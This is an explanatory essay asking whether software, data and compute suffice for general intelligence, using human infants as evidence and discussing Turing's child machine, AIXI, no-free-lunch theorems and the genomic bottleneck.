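# Is General Intelligence Only a Matter of the Right Software? The Argument from Human Infants

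## What is being asked, and the terms it uses

A newborn human can cry, suck, grasp a finger and turn towards a voice, but can do little else. About twenty years later, the same person can speak at least one language, read, count, cook and judge other people's moods, and has usually learned or begun learning a trade. Humans did not evolve to drive lorries or fill in tax returns, yet ordinary people learn to do both. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told a symposium there that a child is the only known learning system that reliably grows into full human intelligence "starting from less" (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2025, *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI*).

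That growth interests researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) because if a child goes from helpless to competent by learning, then perhaps a machine with the right learning software, enough experience and enough computing could do the same. People who argue over this inference often use the same words for different things, starting with "intelligence".

### General intelligence, capacity and competence

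People who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others. Psychologists have long used the phrase "general intelligence" for what lies behind this pattern, and they call the common factor *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that the debate about general intelligence in machines has developed largely without reference to their work. Psychologists use *g* to compare people, whereas the argument from infants concerns something that nearly all people share. Here, general intelligence means the ability to become competent at almost any task a human can learn, including tasks that nobody prepared the learner for.

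The word "become" in that definition distinguishes capacity, the ability to acquire skills, from competence, which is already having them. A newborn has the capacity but very little competence. A chess program is competent enough at chess to beat every living player, but it will never learn an unrelated skill such as making tea.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with general intelligence, differ in whether they measure the skills a system has or how efficiently it acquires them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires a machine's mental skills to be at least as broad and deep as an educated adult's. It proposes measuring them with the test batteries that psychologists give to people and converting the results into a score from 0% to 100%, on which a healthy baby would score close to zero. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019)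 instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had. It treats skill as only the output of that process. Chollet insists on counting prior knowledge and experience because a designer with an unlimited supply of either can build a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but hardly generalises.

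Some researchers object to calling humans general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use chess as an example. Magnus Carlsen represents the peak of human adaptation to chess, yet programs that are not hard to write play far better than he does. Goldfeder and his co-authors argue that people feel general because they cannot perceive the tasks beyond their abilities. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and his co-authors answer that no brain ever gets enough of these, and that under real limits humans can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems.

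They are probably right about the sliver. But a definition limited to tasks a human can learn doesn't cover the rest, and the infant is evidence only about that human range. The same paper is more useful for how it classifies existing definitions. It sorts them by whether a machine must *do* tasks or *learn* them, and by whether the tasks are all tasks, important tasks, tasks humans can do, or important tasks humans can do. General intelligence as defined above falls under learning tasks that humans can do.

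### Software, and what the software learns

In this argument, "software" means everything in place before learning starts: the architecture, the learning algorithm, the objective and the starting settings. This is narrower than the usual meaning because it excludes what the system later learns, even though an engineer would store both on the same disk.

*microgpt* (Karpathy, 2026) shows the difference in 200 lines of Python code, which build and train a small version of the kind of network behind ChatGPT. The network is trained on 32,033 first names to predict each name one character at a time. Each prediction assigns probabilities to 27 symbols, one of which marks the beginning and end of a name. The network computes these probabilities from the characters so far and 4,192 adjustable numbers. The program first sets those numbers at random. At that stage, every symbol gets roughly the same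 probability, and any "name" the network produced would be a jumble.

Training then repeats one loop a thousand times, with one name each time. The program runs the network over the name and computes an error, or loss, for each character. The loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the character that actually came next. The loss is zero if *p* is 1, and it grows without limit as *p* falls towards zero. The program then works backwards through the calculation, a procedure called backpropagation, to find whether a small increase in each of the 4,192 numbers would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Finally, it changes each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

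The loss starts at about 3.3, the value for random guessing among 27 symbols, and falls to around 2.37. The probability assigned to the correct next character therefore rises from a little under 4% to about 9%. That is still poor prediction, but after a minute or so on a laptop the network produces "kamon", "karia" and "vialan", which at least look like names.

The code stayed the same between the random jumble and "karia", and only the 4,192 numbers changed. If the same program is trained on a list of cities instead, as Karpathy suggests, it will learn to produce plausible city names. Scientists who use artificial networks as models of the brain make much the same distinction between what is designed and what is learned. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* lists the objective, the learning rule and the architecture as the three central components that are designed. In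 *Superposition mechanism as a neural basis for understanding others*, the network's adjustable numbers start out random, without any specific function, and "learning" means adjusting them towards an objective.

A system learns from scratch if its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through learning. The learning machinery may still be elaborate. Karpathy's network learns from scratch, although a good deal of human ingenuity went into its 200 lines of code.

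Counting a network's starting settings as software leaves a loophole in the definition. Someone could copy the final numbers out of a fully trained network and call them the starting settings of a new one. Those numbers would then count as software, and the claim that the right software is enough for general intelligence would be trivially true. The claim is substantive only if the software contains much less information than the finished system, which is one reason the small size of the human genome matters to the argument.

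### Data, compute and the parts of a learning machine

Data are what a learner learns from, such as the names given to Karpathy's program, or everything a child sees, hears, touches and causes by its own actions. Compute is the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is one basic arithmetic operation on two numbers. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of competence.

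Parameters are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. Karpathy's network has 4,192. He says GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.6 billion, and current models have hundreds of billions. The rough counterparts in a brain are synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The architecture is the fixed layout in which the parameters operate, and the objective is the quantity that learning is meant to improve, such as reward or accuracy in predicting the next word.

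Most leading AI systems now use an architecture called the transformer (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Its characteristic feature is attention, a mechanism that lets the calculation at one point in a text use information from the most relevant earlier points. For instance, when Karpathy's network reaches the second "m" of "emma", attention can let it use the fact that the letter two places back was a vowel.

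Every learner, whatever its architecture, has an inductive bias, which makes it find some patterns more easily than others from the same data. Goldfeder and his co-authors cite Wolpert and Macready's 1997 "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning algorithm is best for every problem. So even a learner that starts from scratch is biased towards some kinds of problem, and much of the dispute about children concerns which kinds they are biased towards and how strongly.

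A language model is a network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, a unit a little shorter than a word on average. To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. This training is a form of self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting hidden or future parts of its data. Nobody has to label the data, because it already contains the right answers. In reinforcement learning, the system produces an output, receives a score, called a reward, and shifts towards outputs that score well.

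Developers train today's leading models in two stages. The first, pre-training, is a long self-supervised stage on billions or trillions of examples. The second, post-training, uses rewards, which can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Karpathy lists several differences between his 200 lines of code and such a model: trillions of tokens instead of 32,000 names, more than a hundred layers instead of one, and thousands of processors running for months. In his view, none of these differences changes the core algorithm.

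The parameters in Karpathy's program stay fixed once training ends, no matter how many names it then produces, whereas a child never stops learning. Continual learning means continuing to learn from new experience during use without losing what one learned before.

### Turing's child machine

The idea of building a machine that grows up is as old as the field of artificial intelligence. In a 1948 report that stayed unpublished for two decades, the mathematician Alan Turing described an infant's cortex as an "unorganised machine", largely random at first and open to training. He turned the idea into a research plan in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). Most of that paper concerns the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and has to tell which is which. Near the end, Turing asked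 how anyone might build a machine that could play the game well.

Turing estimated that a machine should not need more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play the imitation game satisfactorily, which was half the content of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by his reckoning. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they never had to discard any work. A faster method seemed desirable to him.

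To find one, he asked how an adult mind comes to be in the state it is in, and named three components: its initial state, say at birth, its education, and its other experience. He suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult's. In the terms set out above, the initial state is the software, and education and other experience supply the data. He was not very worried about compute, because parts of the machines of 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which he took to be a margin of safety.

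The plan would save labour only if the child program were much simpler than the adult one, and Turing acknowledged that this was a hope. He wrote that the child's brain was "presumably" like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He left open whether to make the child machine as simple as possible or to build in a complete system of logical inference. In their talk *Developing Intelligence Mission*, Tenenbaum, Saxe and Schulz (2022) point to the "presumably" and credit Turing with recognising that he did not know what the child's brain was like. They hold that developmental science has since found much more built into infants than a blank notebook would suggest.

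Turing did not expect to get a good child machine on the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can think of a change that will fix it.

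Turing's remarks on teaching anticipate reinforcement learning and one of its limits. A machine can be built so that a reward makes the preceding behaviour more likely and a punishment makes it less likely. But if the teacher has no other channel, the pupil can receive no more information than there are rewards and punishments, and a child who had to discover a whole poem this way would be punished many times. Turing therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel, such as a symbolic language for giving orders. He was less concerned about whether the machine had limbs and eyes. The case of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy and became an author, convinced him that education needs only some means of two-way communication.

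Turing also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if the machine always obeys them. Separating software from learning resolves this puzzle. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, while the others stay fixed, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States, under which ordinary laws can change.

### Two questions that people run together

Turing's plan depends on a claim about what is possible in principle. Whether anyone has yet written the right child program is a separate question, but people arguing about AI easily confuse the two.

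The question of sufficiency is whether software, data and compute are together enough for general intelligence. They are enough if some program, known or unknown, would become generally intelligent given enough data and compute. Otherwise, even the best possible program would need something else, perhaps a living body or a human upbringing. These two are hard to classify because either might matter only as a source of data, which is how Turing treated them.

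The strength of the claim that the right software is "enough" also depends on how much data and compute the software can use. If there is no limit, the claim is fairly weak. The claim that some program could manage on roughly what a child gets is far stronger, and evidence for the weaker claim need not support it.

The question of what is missing arises only for those who accept sufficiency. It asks how far existing software is from the right software. The software may need only scale, meaning more data, parameters and compute with the software otherwise unchanged, or it may lack one idea or several. An idea here means a change to the architecture, learning algorithm, objective or starting settings that no affordable amount of scale could replace. Those who favour scale often cite scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error on its training objective from its number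 of parameters and amount of training data. These formulas do not predict which tasks a model will be able to learn at a given level of error, so that has to be established separately.

The two questions call for different evidence. A human child's success cannot show that transformers only need to be made larger, because a child is not a transformer. If a transformer fails at something every toddler manages, that does not show that software, data and compute are insufficient, because a different program might succeed. But if the failure persisted as the transformer was scaled up, it would count against the view that scale is all that is missing. If an existing architecture became generally intelligent just by being enlarged, that would settle both questions.

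Even then people might disagree about how many ideas it had taken, because there is no agreed way to count them. Karpathy builds up his program in six versions, from a table that counts which letter follows which, through backpropagation and attention, to the method that adjusts the parameters. Readers could count this as one idea, next-token prediction with a transformer, or as half a dozen. The boundary between an idea and scale is also unclear. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training techniques and from extra computing at the time of use, when a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Developers adopted these together, although spending more computing on each answer looks like scale and training a model to use the intermediate steps well looks more like an idea.

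## The argument from the human infant, premise by premise

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of the company Safe Superintelligence, talked to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 about why people need so much less data than today's models and learn so much more robustly. He said that he had opinions about how a machine might match them but could not discuss these in detail. Still, he called the fact that people are like that "a proof that it can be done". The inference is usually about as quick as that. In full it runs:

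1. Healthy human infants reliably become general intelligences.
2. What an infant starts with has a compact specification.
3. The experience an infant learns from is limited.
4. The infant's brain performs a limited amount of calculation while it learns.
5. A computer can carry out everything in this process that matters to the result.

*Therefore a program of limited size exists that yields general intelligence from limited data and compute.*

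6. AI developers already have that much data and compute.

*Therefore only the software can be lacking.*

General intelligence here means the ability to learn what humans can learn, so premise 1 is nearly true by definition. The word "reliably" still matters, because luck might explain the result if only one infant in a million grew up able to learn new trades. Billions of children have done so, in cities, deserts and fishing villages, so whatever they start with must work across a wide range of experience. Premises 2, 3 and 4 are quantitative claims that depend on figures such as the size of the genome, the hours a child spends awake and the number of its synapses.

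### Whether the steps follow

The step from the first five premises to the program has a gap. The conclusion requires a single program with both a compact specification and limited calculation, but these might belong to two different programs. A program that contained the human genome and the laws of chemistry, and simulated the growth of a fertilised egg molecule by molecule, would be compact but would need vastly more computing than a brain does. A program that tracked only the firing of nerve cells and the strength of synapses would need far less computing, but its author would have to write down how billions of nerve cells connect in a newborn, and that list would not be compact.

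There is probably a simpler way to describe the infant brain than by its chemistry. If the genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one, it must lay them down by general rules and some chance. A programmer could in principle use similar rules to build the network directly, without simulating the chemistry. But this assumes that some simpler level of description captures everything important, which the premises do not prove.

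The choice of level greatly affects the amount of calculation required. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, a post on how much computing a brain-like learner would need, gives the example of about thirty neurons wired so that a wave of activity circles through them forever. A computer can simulate all thirty neurons and their connections, or it can calculate sin(ωt + φ) in one line. On this reasoning, people who understood how the brain learns could run the same method with much less calculation than they would need to simulate its neurons.

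The meaning of "data" can also change between premise 3 and premise 6. A child gets little data, but much of it responds to what the child has just done, and much of it comes from adults who adapt what they say to the child. Developers have more text than any child will ever hear, but premise 6 makes the stronger claim that they have enough data of a suitable kind.

The last step is a process of elimination. If general intelligence takes only software, data and compute, and developers have enough data and compute, then anything still missing must be software. This follows only if the aim is to build a general intelligence with no more data and compute than a child uses, because worse software might be enough with much more of both.

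In a draft report forecasting when AI would transform the world, Ajeya Cotra argued that if a childhood's worth of computing were enough, some rich company would already have trained a general intelligence. This was one of her reasons for giving only 5% weight to the estimate based on a human lifetime. *Brain-inspired AGI* answers that nobody can run an algorithm before someone finds it. Cotra's point counts against the claim that existing software would succeed with a childhood's worth of computing, but not against the claim that some unknown program would.

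### Can a computer do what matters in a growing brain?

Premise 5 takes the argument from biology to machines. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, defends it in an essay for the Oxford Martin School (2012) by appealing to the universality of computation. On this principle, a general-purpose computer with the right program and enough time and memory can emulate, to any level of detail, whatever the laws of physics require a physical object to do. A brain is a physical object, so a computer can emulate one.

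The philosopher John Searle has objected that people always compare the mind to the technology of their day, such as steam engines and telegraph systems in the past. Deutsch replies that universality is not a metaphor, because it follows from known physics. Computers do differ from those earlier machines, since one computer can simulate both a steam engine and a telegraph, while a steam engine cannot do a telegraph's job. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), is more cautious than Deutsch and describes the claim that a computer can simulate every physically possible process as a widely accepted conjecture that some people dispute.

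Turing considered the objection that a digital computer can never track a brain exactly. The computer works in separate steps, whereas the nervous system is continuous, and a small error about the size of an impulse reaching a nerve cell may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. He replied with the example of the differential analyser, a simpler machine that also works with continuous quantities and might give a slightly wrong value when asked for π. A digital computer could not predict its exact answer, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Similarly, the argument from infants requires only that the program grow up as competent as children generally do, not that it think the thoughts of one particular child.

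The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose raises a more serious difficulty by questioning whether the relevant physics is computable. He has proposed that explaining consciousness may require new physics, perhaps connected with the collapse of the wave function, the step in quantum theory where many possible outcomes become one. If no computer could simulate that physics, and children depended on it to learn, premise 5 would be false.

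Penrose and the philosopher John Lucas argue from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed that if a set of formal rules is rich enough for arithmetic and never leads to a contradiction, we can construct a true statement that those rules cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose hold that a human mathematician can nevertheless see that the statement is true, so the mathematician cannot be following those rules. They apply the same argument to every other set of rules and, since a computer always follows some set of rules, conclude that the mind is not a computer.

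Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replies that the Gödel argument assumes that minds are infallible deduction machines. A system's Gödel statement is guaranteed to be true only if its rules never lead to a contradiction. People contradict themselves, and a mathematician who cannot be sure that her reasoning is consistent is no better placed than a machine to see that her own Gödel statement is true. A learning machine doesn't have to be infallible either. Turing remarked that what a machine has learnt never gives completely certain results, since otherwise the machine could not unlearn it.

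Hutter's reply deals with the argument from logic, but it cannot rule out new physics. New physics would defeat premise 5 only if it existed, no computer could simulate it, and it played a part in how children become competent. Even if consciousness depended on it, learning to cook or to speak Portuguese might not. Nobody has shown that any of these conditions holds, so premise 5 looks safe, though it rests on current physics and not on a proof.

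Others suggest that the brain is a quantum computer. Deutsch finds it implausible that this explains the brain's special abilities, and he reports that most researchers in the theory of quantum computation agree, though his essay does not give their reasons. Even if the brain were a quantum computer, premise 5 would still hold because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, but premise 4 might fail because the simulation can take enormously more steps than the original. Sutskever similarly worries that ordinary nerve cells may do more computing than people assume, which could make human-like learning harder to reproduce.

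### The limiting case: unlimited computing

The word "limited" is easy to overlook in premises 3 and 4 and the first conclusion. Removing the limit on compute shows how much the argument depends on that word.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, since a program could follow every possible line of play to the end, but would not by itself make AI trivial. Driving a car or surviving in the wild would still be hard, because nobody has defined those problems precisely enough for a program to search through possible answers. Hutter tries to supply that definition with his theory.

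It builds on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Suppose a learner has seen the digits 0101010101 and must predict the next one with no information about their source. Solomonoff's learner considers every program whose output begins with those ten digits. It gives each program a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so one extra bit halves the weight. Then, for each possible next digit, it adds up the weights of the programs that predict it. A program that prints "01" forever predicts a 0. A program that prints "01" five times and then prints only 1s predicts a 1, but it needs extra instructions. If those take ten more bits, it gets 1/1,024 of the weight of the simpler program, so the learner assigns a high probability to 0.

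This procedure, now called Solomonoff induction, keeps every explanation that fits the data but favours the simpler ones. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes it as a universal, though incomputable, solution to all problems of passive prediction, in which the learner only watches. No other method makes fewer mistakes on average across all computable worlds, when simpler worlds count for more.

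An infant also acts. Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent, extends Solomonoff's method to action. Its life consists of cycles numbered from 1 to m. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, such as moving a limb, and then receives an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, together with a reward rₖ, which is a number. AIXI chooses its action by this rule:

aₖ := arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

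The curly brackets show what each operation ranges over. The rule is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might be the agent's world, and U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The last sum includes only programs for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. This means that when U runs q with the agent's actions as input, it must output exactly the observations and rewards the agent has already had, followed by one possible sequence of future ones. The term 2^(−ℓ(q)) is Solomonoff's weight, which makes simple worlds count for more than complicated ones.

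The sum rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life. The agent does not know what the world will send back, so each Σ{oₖrₖ} averages over the possible observations and rewards, using the weights of the programs that would produce them. Each max picks the best action for its cycle. The two operations alternate because the agent will see the result of each action before choosing the next, much as a chess player plans a reply to each move the opponent might make. The "arg max" returns the action that leads to the highest expected total, not the total itself.

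A program drops out of the last sum as soon as its output contradicts what the agent has experienced, and the agent's expectations shift to the programs that remain, so the rule needs no separate step for learning. If trying something out is likely to bring more reward later, the rule already counts that in the action's favour, so exploration needs no extra term.

Hutter compares AIXI to an extreme kind of newborn. It starts with almost no knowledge of our world and would have to learn to see, speak and move. A robot with an AIXI brain would need a teacher at first, because otherwise it would run out of battery. He argues that it could learn any learnable task, probably better than any other unbiased agent, but he can prove only weaker claims. One is that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Another is that, in environments where this is possible,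 a variant of AIXI eventually earns as much reward as an agent that knew its environment from the start. He acknowledges that most of his claims about AIXI's abilities are still unproven.

So if there were no limits on computation, AIXI's one-line rule would already be a strong candidate for the right software. But no computer can apply the rule exactly, because it would have to know what every possible program does, and no general test can identify which programs run forever. A computer can only get closer to AIXI's choice, and it cannot tell when it has reached it.

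Hutter defined a version that a computer could run, called AIXI*tl*. By his formal measure, it does at least as well as any agent whose program is at most l bits long and takes at most t steps per cycle. Its computing time is of the order of t·2^l. If l is 1,000 bits, enough for only 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10³⁰¹, which is more steps than any computer will ever perform. A practical descendant, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned to play noughts and crosses, a miniature form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. Making the method practical took further ideas, including replacing the set of all programs with a much narrower family of predictors.

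AIXI also has faults that more computing would not fix. It considers only computable worlds but is itself incomputable, so it cannot represent itself or another AIXI as part of its surroundings. Genewein and colleagues cite recent work that extends the theory to deal with this. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and so on the choice of U. In a language where a single symbol stood for an entire encyclopaedia, a world containing that encyclopaedia would count as simple. The usual defence is that an interpreter of fixed length can always translate one language into another, and that this length stops mattering given enough data. But for a learner with only as much data as a child, the choice of language matters a great deal.

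### Why "no free lunch" is not a refutation

Some people cite the "no free lunch" theorems to reject the idea of a general learning program. According to these theorems, no learning algorithm beats any other when their performance is averaged over all possible problems.

A small example shows why they are true. Suppose someone knows which of five kinds of mushroom are poisonous and has to guess about a sixth. Only two ways of labelling all six kinds match the five known labels, one with the sixth kind safe and one with it poisonous. Averaged over these two possibilities, any guess is right half the time, even one based on careful reasoning about colour and smell. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) cites the general result that every learner is right on exactly 50% of unseen examples, averaged over all yes-or-no classification problems.

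The average includes many worlds that nobody lives in. Most long strings of labels have no pattern, so the shortest way to describe one is to write it out in full. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself, because there are too few short descriptions. A uniform average therefore covers worlds where the past almost never helps predict the future, and no learner could do well there. Children all grow up in one world, where unsupported objects fall, faces stay recognisable from day to day and a word heard this morning usually means the same thing tonight.

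*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) replaces the uniform average with one that gives simpler problems more weight, and proves that some algorithms then do better than others. The best of them, like AIXI, are computable only in the limit. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* adds that the problems people care about share much structure, and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit it well.

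The theorems apply to brains as much as to computers. If they ruled out general learning, they would rule it out in children too, and premise 1 would be false. They do show that a successful learner must have a bias that fits its world, so a child's starting specification has to contain such a bias, whether it is a broad preference for simple patterns or detailed expectations about objects and people.

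Demis Hassabis accepted this limit in a dispute with Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post at Meta, over whether human intelligence is general at all. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. He argued that a brain could still learn anything computable because brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, or general-purpose computers. That does not establish his conclusion, because a machine that could compute something with the right program will not necessarily learn it from the data it gets. An ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and it learns nothing until someone installs a program that learns.

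### What the existence of a program leaves open

If the first five premises hold, a suitable program exists, though it need not be the only one. Evolution had to work with nerve cells, and *Brain-inspired AGI* estimates that silicon chips are about ten million times faster. A chip can therefore use methods that need long chains of steps, which would take a brain far too long.

The infant also does not show that today's architectures are inadequate. Genewein and colleagues describe how they might succeed without resembling a child. Developers pre-train networks on a prediction task, and Solomonoff induction is the ideal form of that task. A large enough network with varied enough data could therefore count as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor that improves with scale. Theoretical work suggests that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does, with planning added on top.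 Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive, and they list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses of present models. There is also no guarantee about the resources this approach would require. It might need far more data than any child gets, and the infant cannot show whether that would be practical.

People who accept that the program exists can still disagree about whether anyone could work it out. Azerbayev (2022) uses the term "legibility hypothesis" for the claim that the algorithm for general intelligence in the human genome is clear enough for a person to deduce and reverse-engineer. He presents the dispute as a dialogue between two imaginary advisers to an AI researcher. Gottfried thinks there is a 95% chance that people can deduce an equivalent of the algorithm, so he expects a conceptual breakthrough.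 Edmund puts the chance at about 1%, so he expects general intelligence to come from large networks that learn from data.

Gottfried's main evidence is the Python interpreter, the program that runs code written in the Python language. It is about a megabyte long and behaves in endlessly varied ways, yet one programmer wrote it. Gottfried reasons that if one person can do that, the whole field can work out the small part of the genome that concerns intelligence. Edmund replies that evolution never selected the brain's algorithm for being easy to understand. He compares it instead to a program of that complexity picked at random, which he thinks people could very seldom work out.

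Neither comparison is fair. A person wrote the interpreter, so it was bound to be understandable to people. But the brain's algorithm is not a random program either, because it has to work on tasks that played no part in its evolution. A short program can certainly be too hard for people to work out. Turing wrote one for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one. Brain researchers can look inside the brain as well as observe its outputs, but a small genome does not guarantee that they will understand what they find.

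Deutsch draws a more hopeful conclusion. He believes that humans have general intelligence and apes do not, so the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA must account for general intelligence. He infers that a single idea may be all that is missing. This inference is shaky even if he is right about apes. Some of those differences might only make the brain bigger, which would be a change of scale rather than a new idea. The differences also work only in combination with everything humans share with chimpanzees, and nobody yet knows how to write that as a program either.

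People may be able to obtain the program without understanding it. Evolution produced one without any understanding, and Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. Edmund similarly plans to let machines search for the program. If the legibility hypothesis is false, a theory of intelligence is unlikely to come before a general intelligence, but building one could still be possible.

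Sutskever offers a reason to think the brain's method of learning is fairly simple. Evolution may have given people a lot of built-in help with things their ancestors did for millions of years, such as moving about. But people are also good at learning mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them for. He takes this as a sign that people have a better general method of learning, not just a complicated stock of inherited knowledge. The inference is reasonable, though mathematics may rely on older abilities, such as a sense of space or quantity, that evolution did have time to shape.

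## What is built into a child before experience begins

Whether children owe their success to a good method of learning or to inherited knowledge depends partly on how much knowledge they could inherit, which the genome limits. The genome is a string of about 3 billion bases, chemical units of four kinds. Each base takes two bits to specify, so the whole string holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, roughly what fits on a CD.

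In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calculates that a list of the brain's connections would need far more space than the genome has. A human brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells with at least a thousand synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying one cell out of 10¹¹ takes 37 bits, so the list would take up 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, without recording the strength of any connection. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if none of the genome were needed for the rest of the body.

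Some animals have genomes large enough to list every connection between their nerve cells. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells, so a table showing which cell connects to which has 302², or about 91,000, entries. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits. The wiring is largely the same among worms of the same inbred strain.

The human genome is too small to specify an adult's synapses, so nobody can use the definition of software to make the claim about infants trivially true by counting those synapses as a newborn's starting settings. The genome needs a living egg cell to work, but an egg has no nerve cells and so no wiring to pass on. Premise 2, that an infant starts from a compact specification, therefore looks sound.

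### What a small genome can still hold

A short rule can specify a very large network. For example, "Connect each cell to its four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Another of Zador's examples is the instruction to find the network that plays the board game Go as well as possible, given the rules. This one-sentence instruction describes a superhuman player, although finding that player takes a great deal of computing.

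The genome's 750 megabytes could hold about 375 million parameters at 16 bits each, nearly a quarter as many as GPT-2 has. That is too little space for a complete list of the brain's wiring, but plenty for strong biases and even some ready-made skills.

Zador thinks evolution has made most animal behavior innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Even a very clever learning algorithm would have little data to learn from in so short a time. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and layouts, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

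He also gives an evolutionary reason to expect this. Suppose two species end up equally skilled as adults, but one has 98% of that skill at birth while the other has 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. More of the first species will survive the month, and they will breed sooner, so the first species will displace the second. Learning is useful when the right behaviour changes too quickly for evolution to keep up. For example, an animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit grows in its own valley.

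This is convincing about spiders but less so about children. Zador himself calls humans an outlier, and in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Why AI needs a genome* he estimates that they spend at least ten times as long learning as other animals. He still believes children learn language easily because they have circuits primed for it. But by his evolutionary argument, a species whose young are helpless for years should have lost out to a better-prepared one, unless learning gave its adults abilities they could not have inherited. Human helplessness is therefore some evidence that much of what adults can do has to be learned.

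### Squeezing a skill through a bottleneck

Zador calls the mismatch between a small genome and a large brain the "genomic bottleneck". In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), he and his colleagues used two artificial neural networks to test how much skill can pass through such a bottleneck. The larger network stands for the brain and performs a task, such as reading handwritten digits. The smaller one stands for the genome and computes how strongly any two neurons in the larger network should connect.

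Each neuron in the digit-reading network has a ten-bit label, loosely modelled on the molecular tags that help real nerve cells connect to the right partners. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs one number, the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every connected pair sets all the connection strengths in the larger network.

The researchers trained the two networks alternately. In each round, the large network practised its task, and the small network then learned to reproduce the large network's connection strengths as closely as it could. This imperfect copy became the large network's starting point for the next round. After 500 rounds, the researchers generated the large network from the small one and tested it without further practice.

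The digit-reading network had 636,010 parameters. A small network with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, generated a version of it that read 94% of digits correctly at the first attempt, compared with about 98% after full training and 10% for guessing. When the small network had only 613 parameters, the version it generated still scored 79%. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, 92-fold compression gave 76% at the first attempt, compared with 89% after full training. A network that played the video game BeamRider kept nearly all its skill even when it was generated from a description about 3,500 times smaller.

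Compression also seemed to discourage odd solutions. Ordinary networks trained to make a simulated cheetah run often made it tumble or slide on its back, while the compressed networks produced only normal running. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones adapted faster.

A short description can encode a skill, but it is less clear from these experiments whether it can also encode an ability to learn. On the photographs, the compressed networks started ahead and then improved along the same curve as networks that started with random numbers. A network with a head start in reading digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a random one, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. These networks were skilled at the start but no better at learning, which is the opposite of a newborn.

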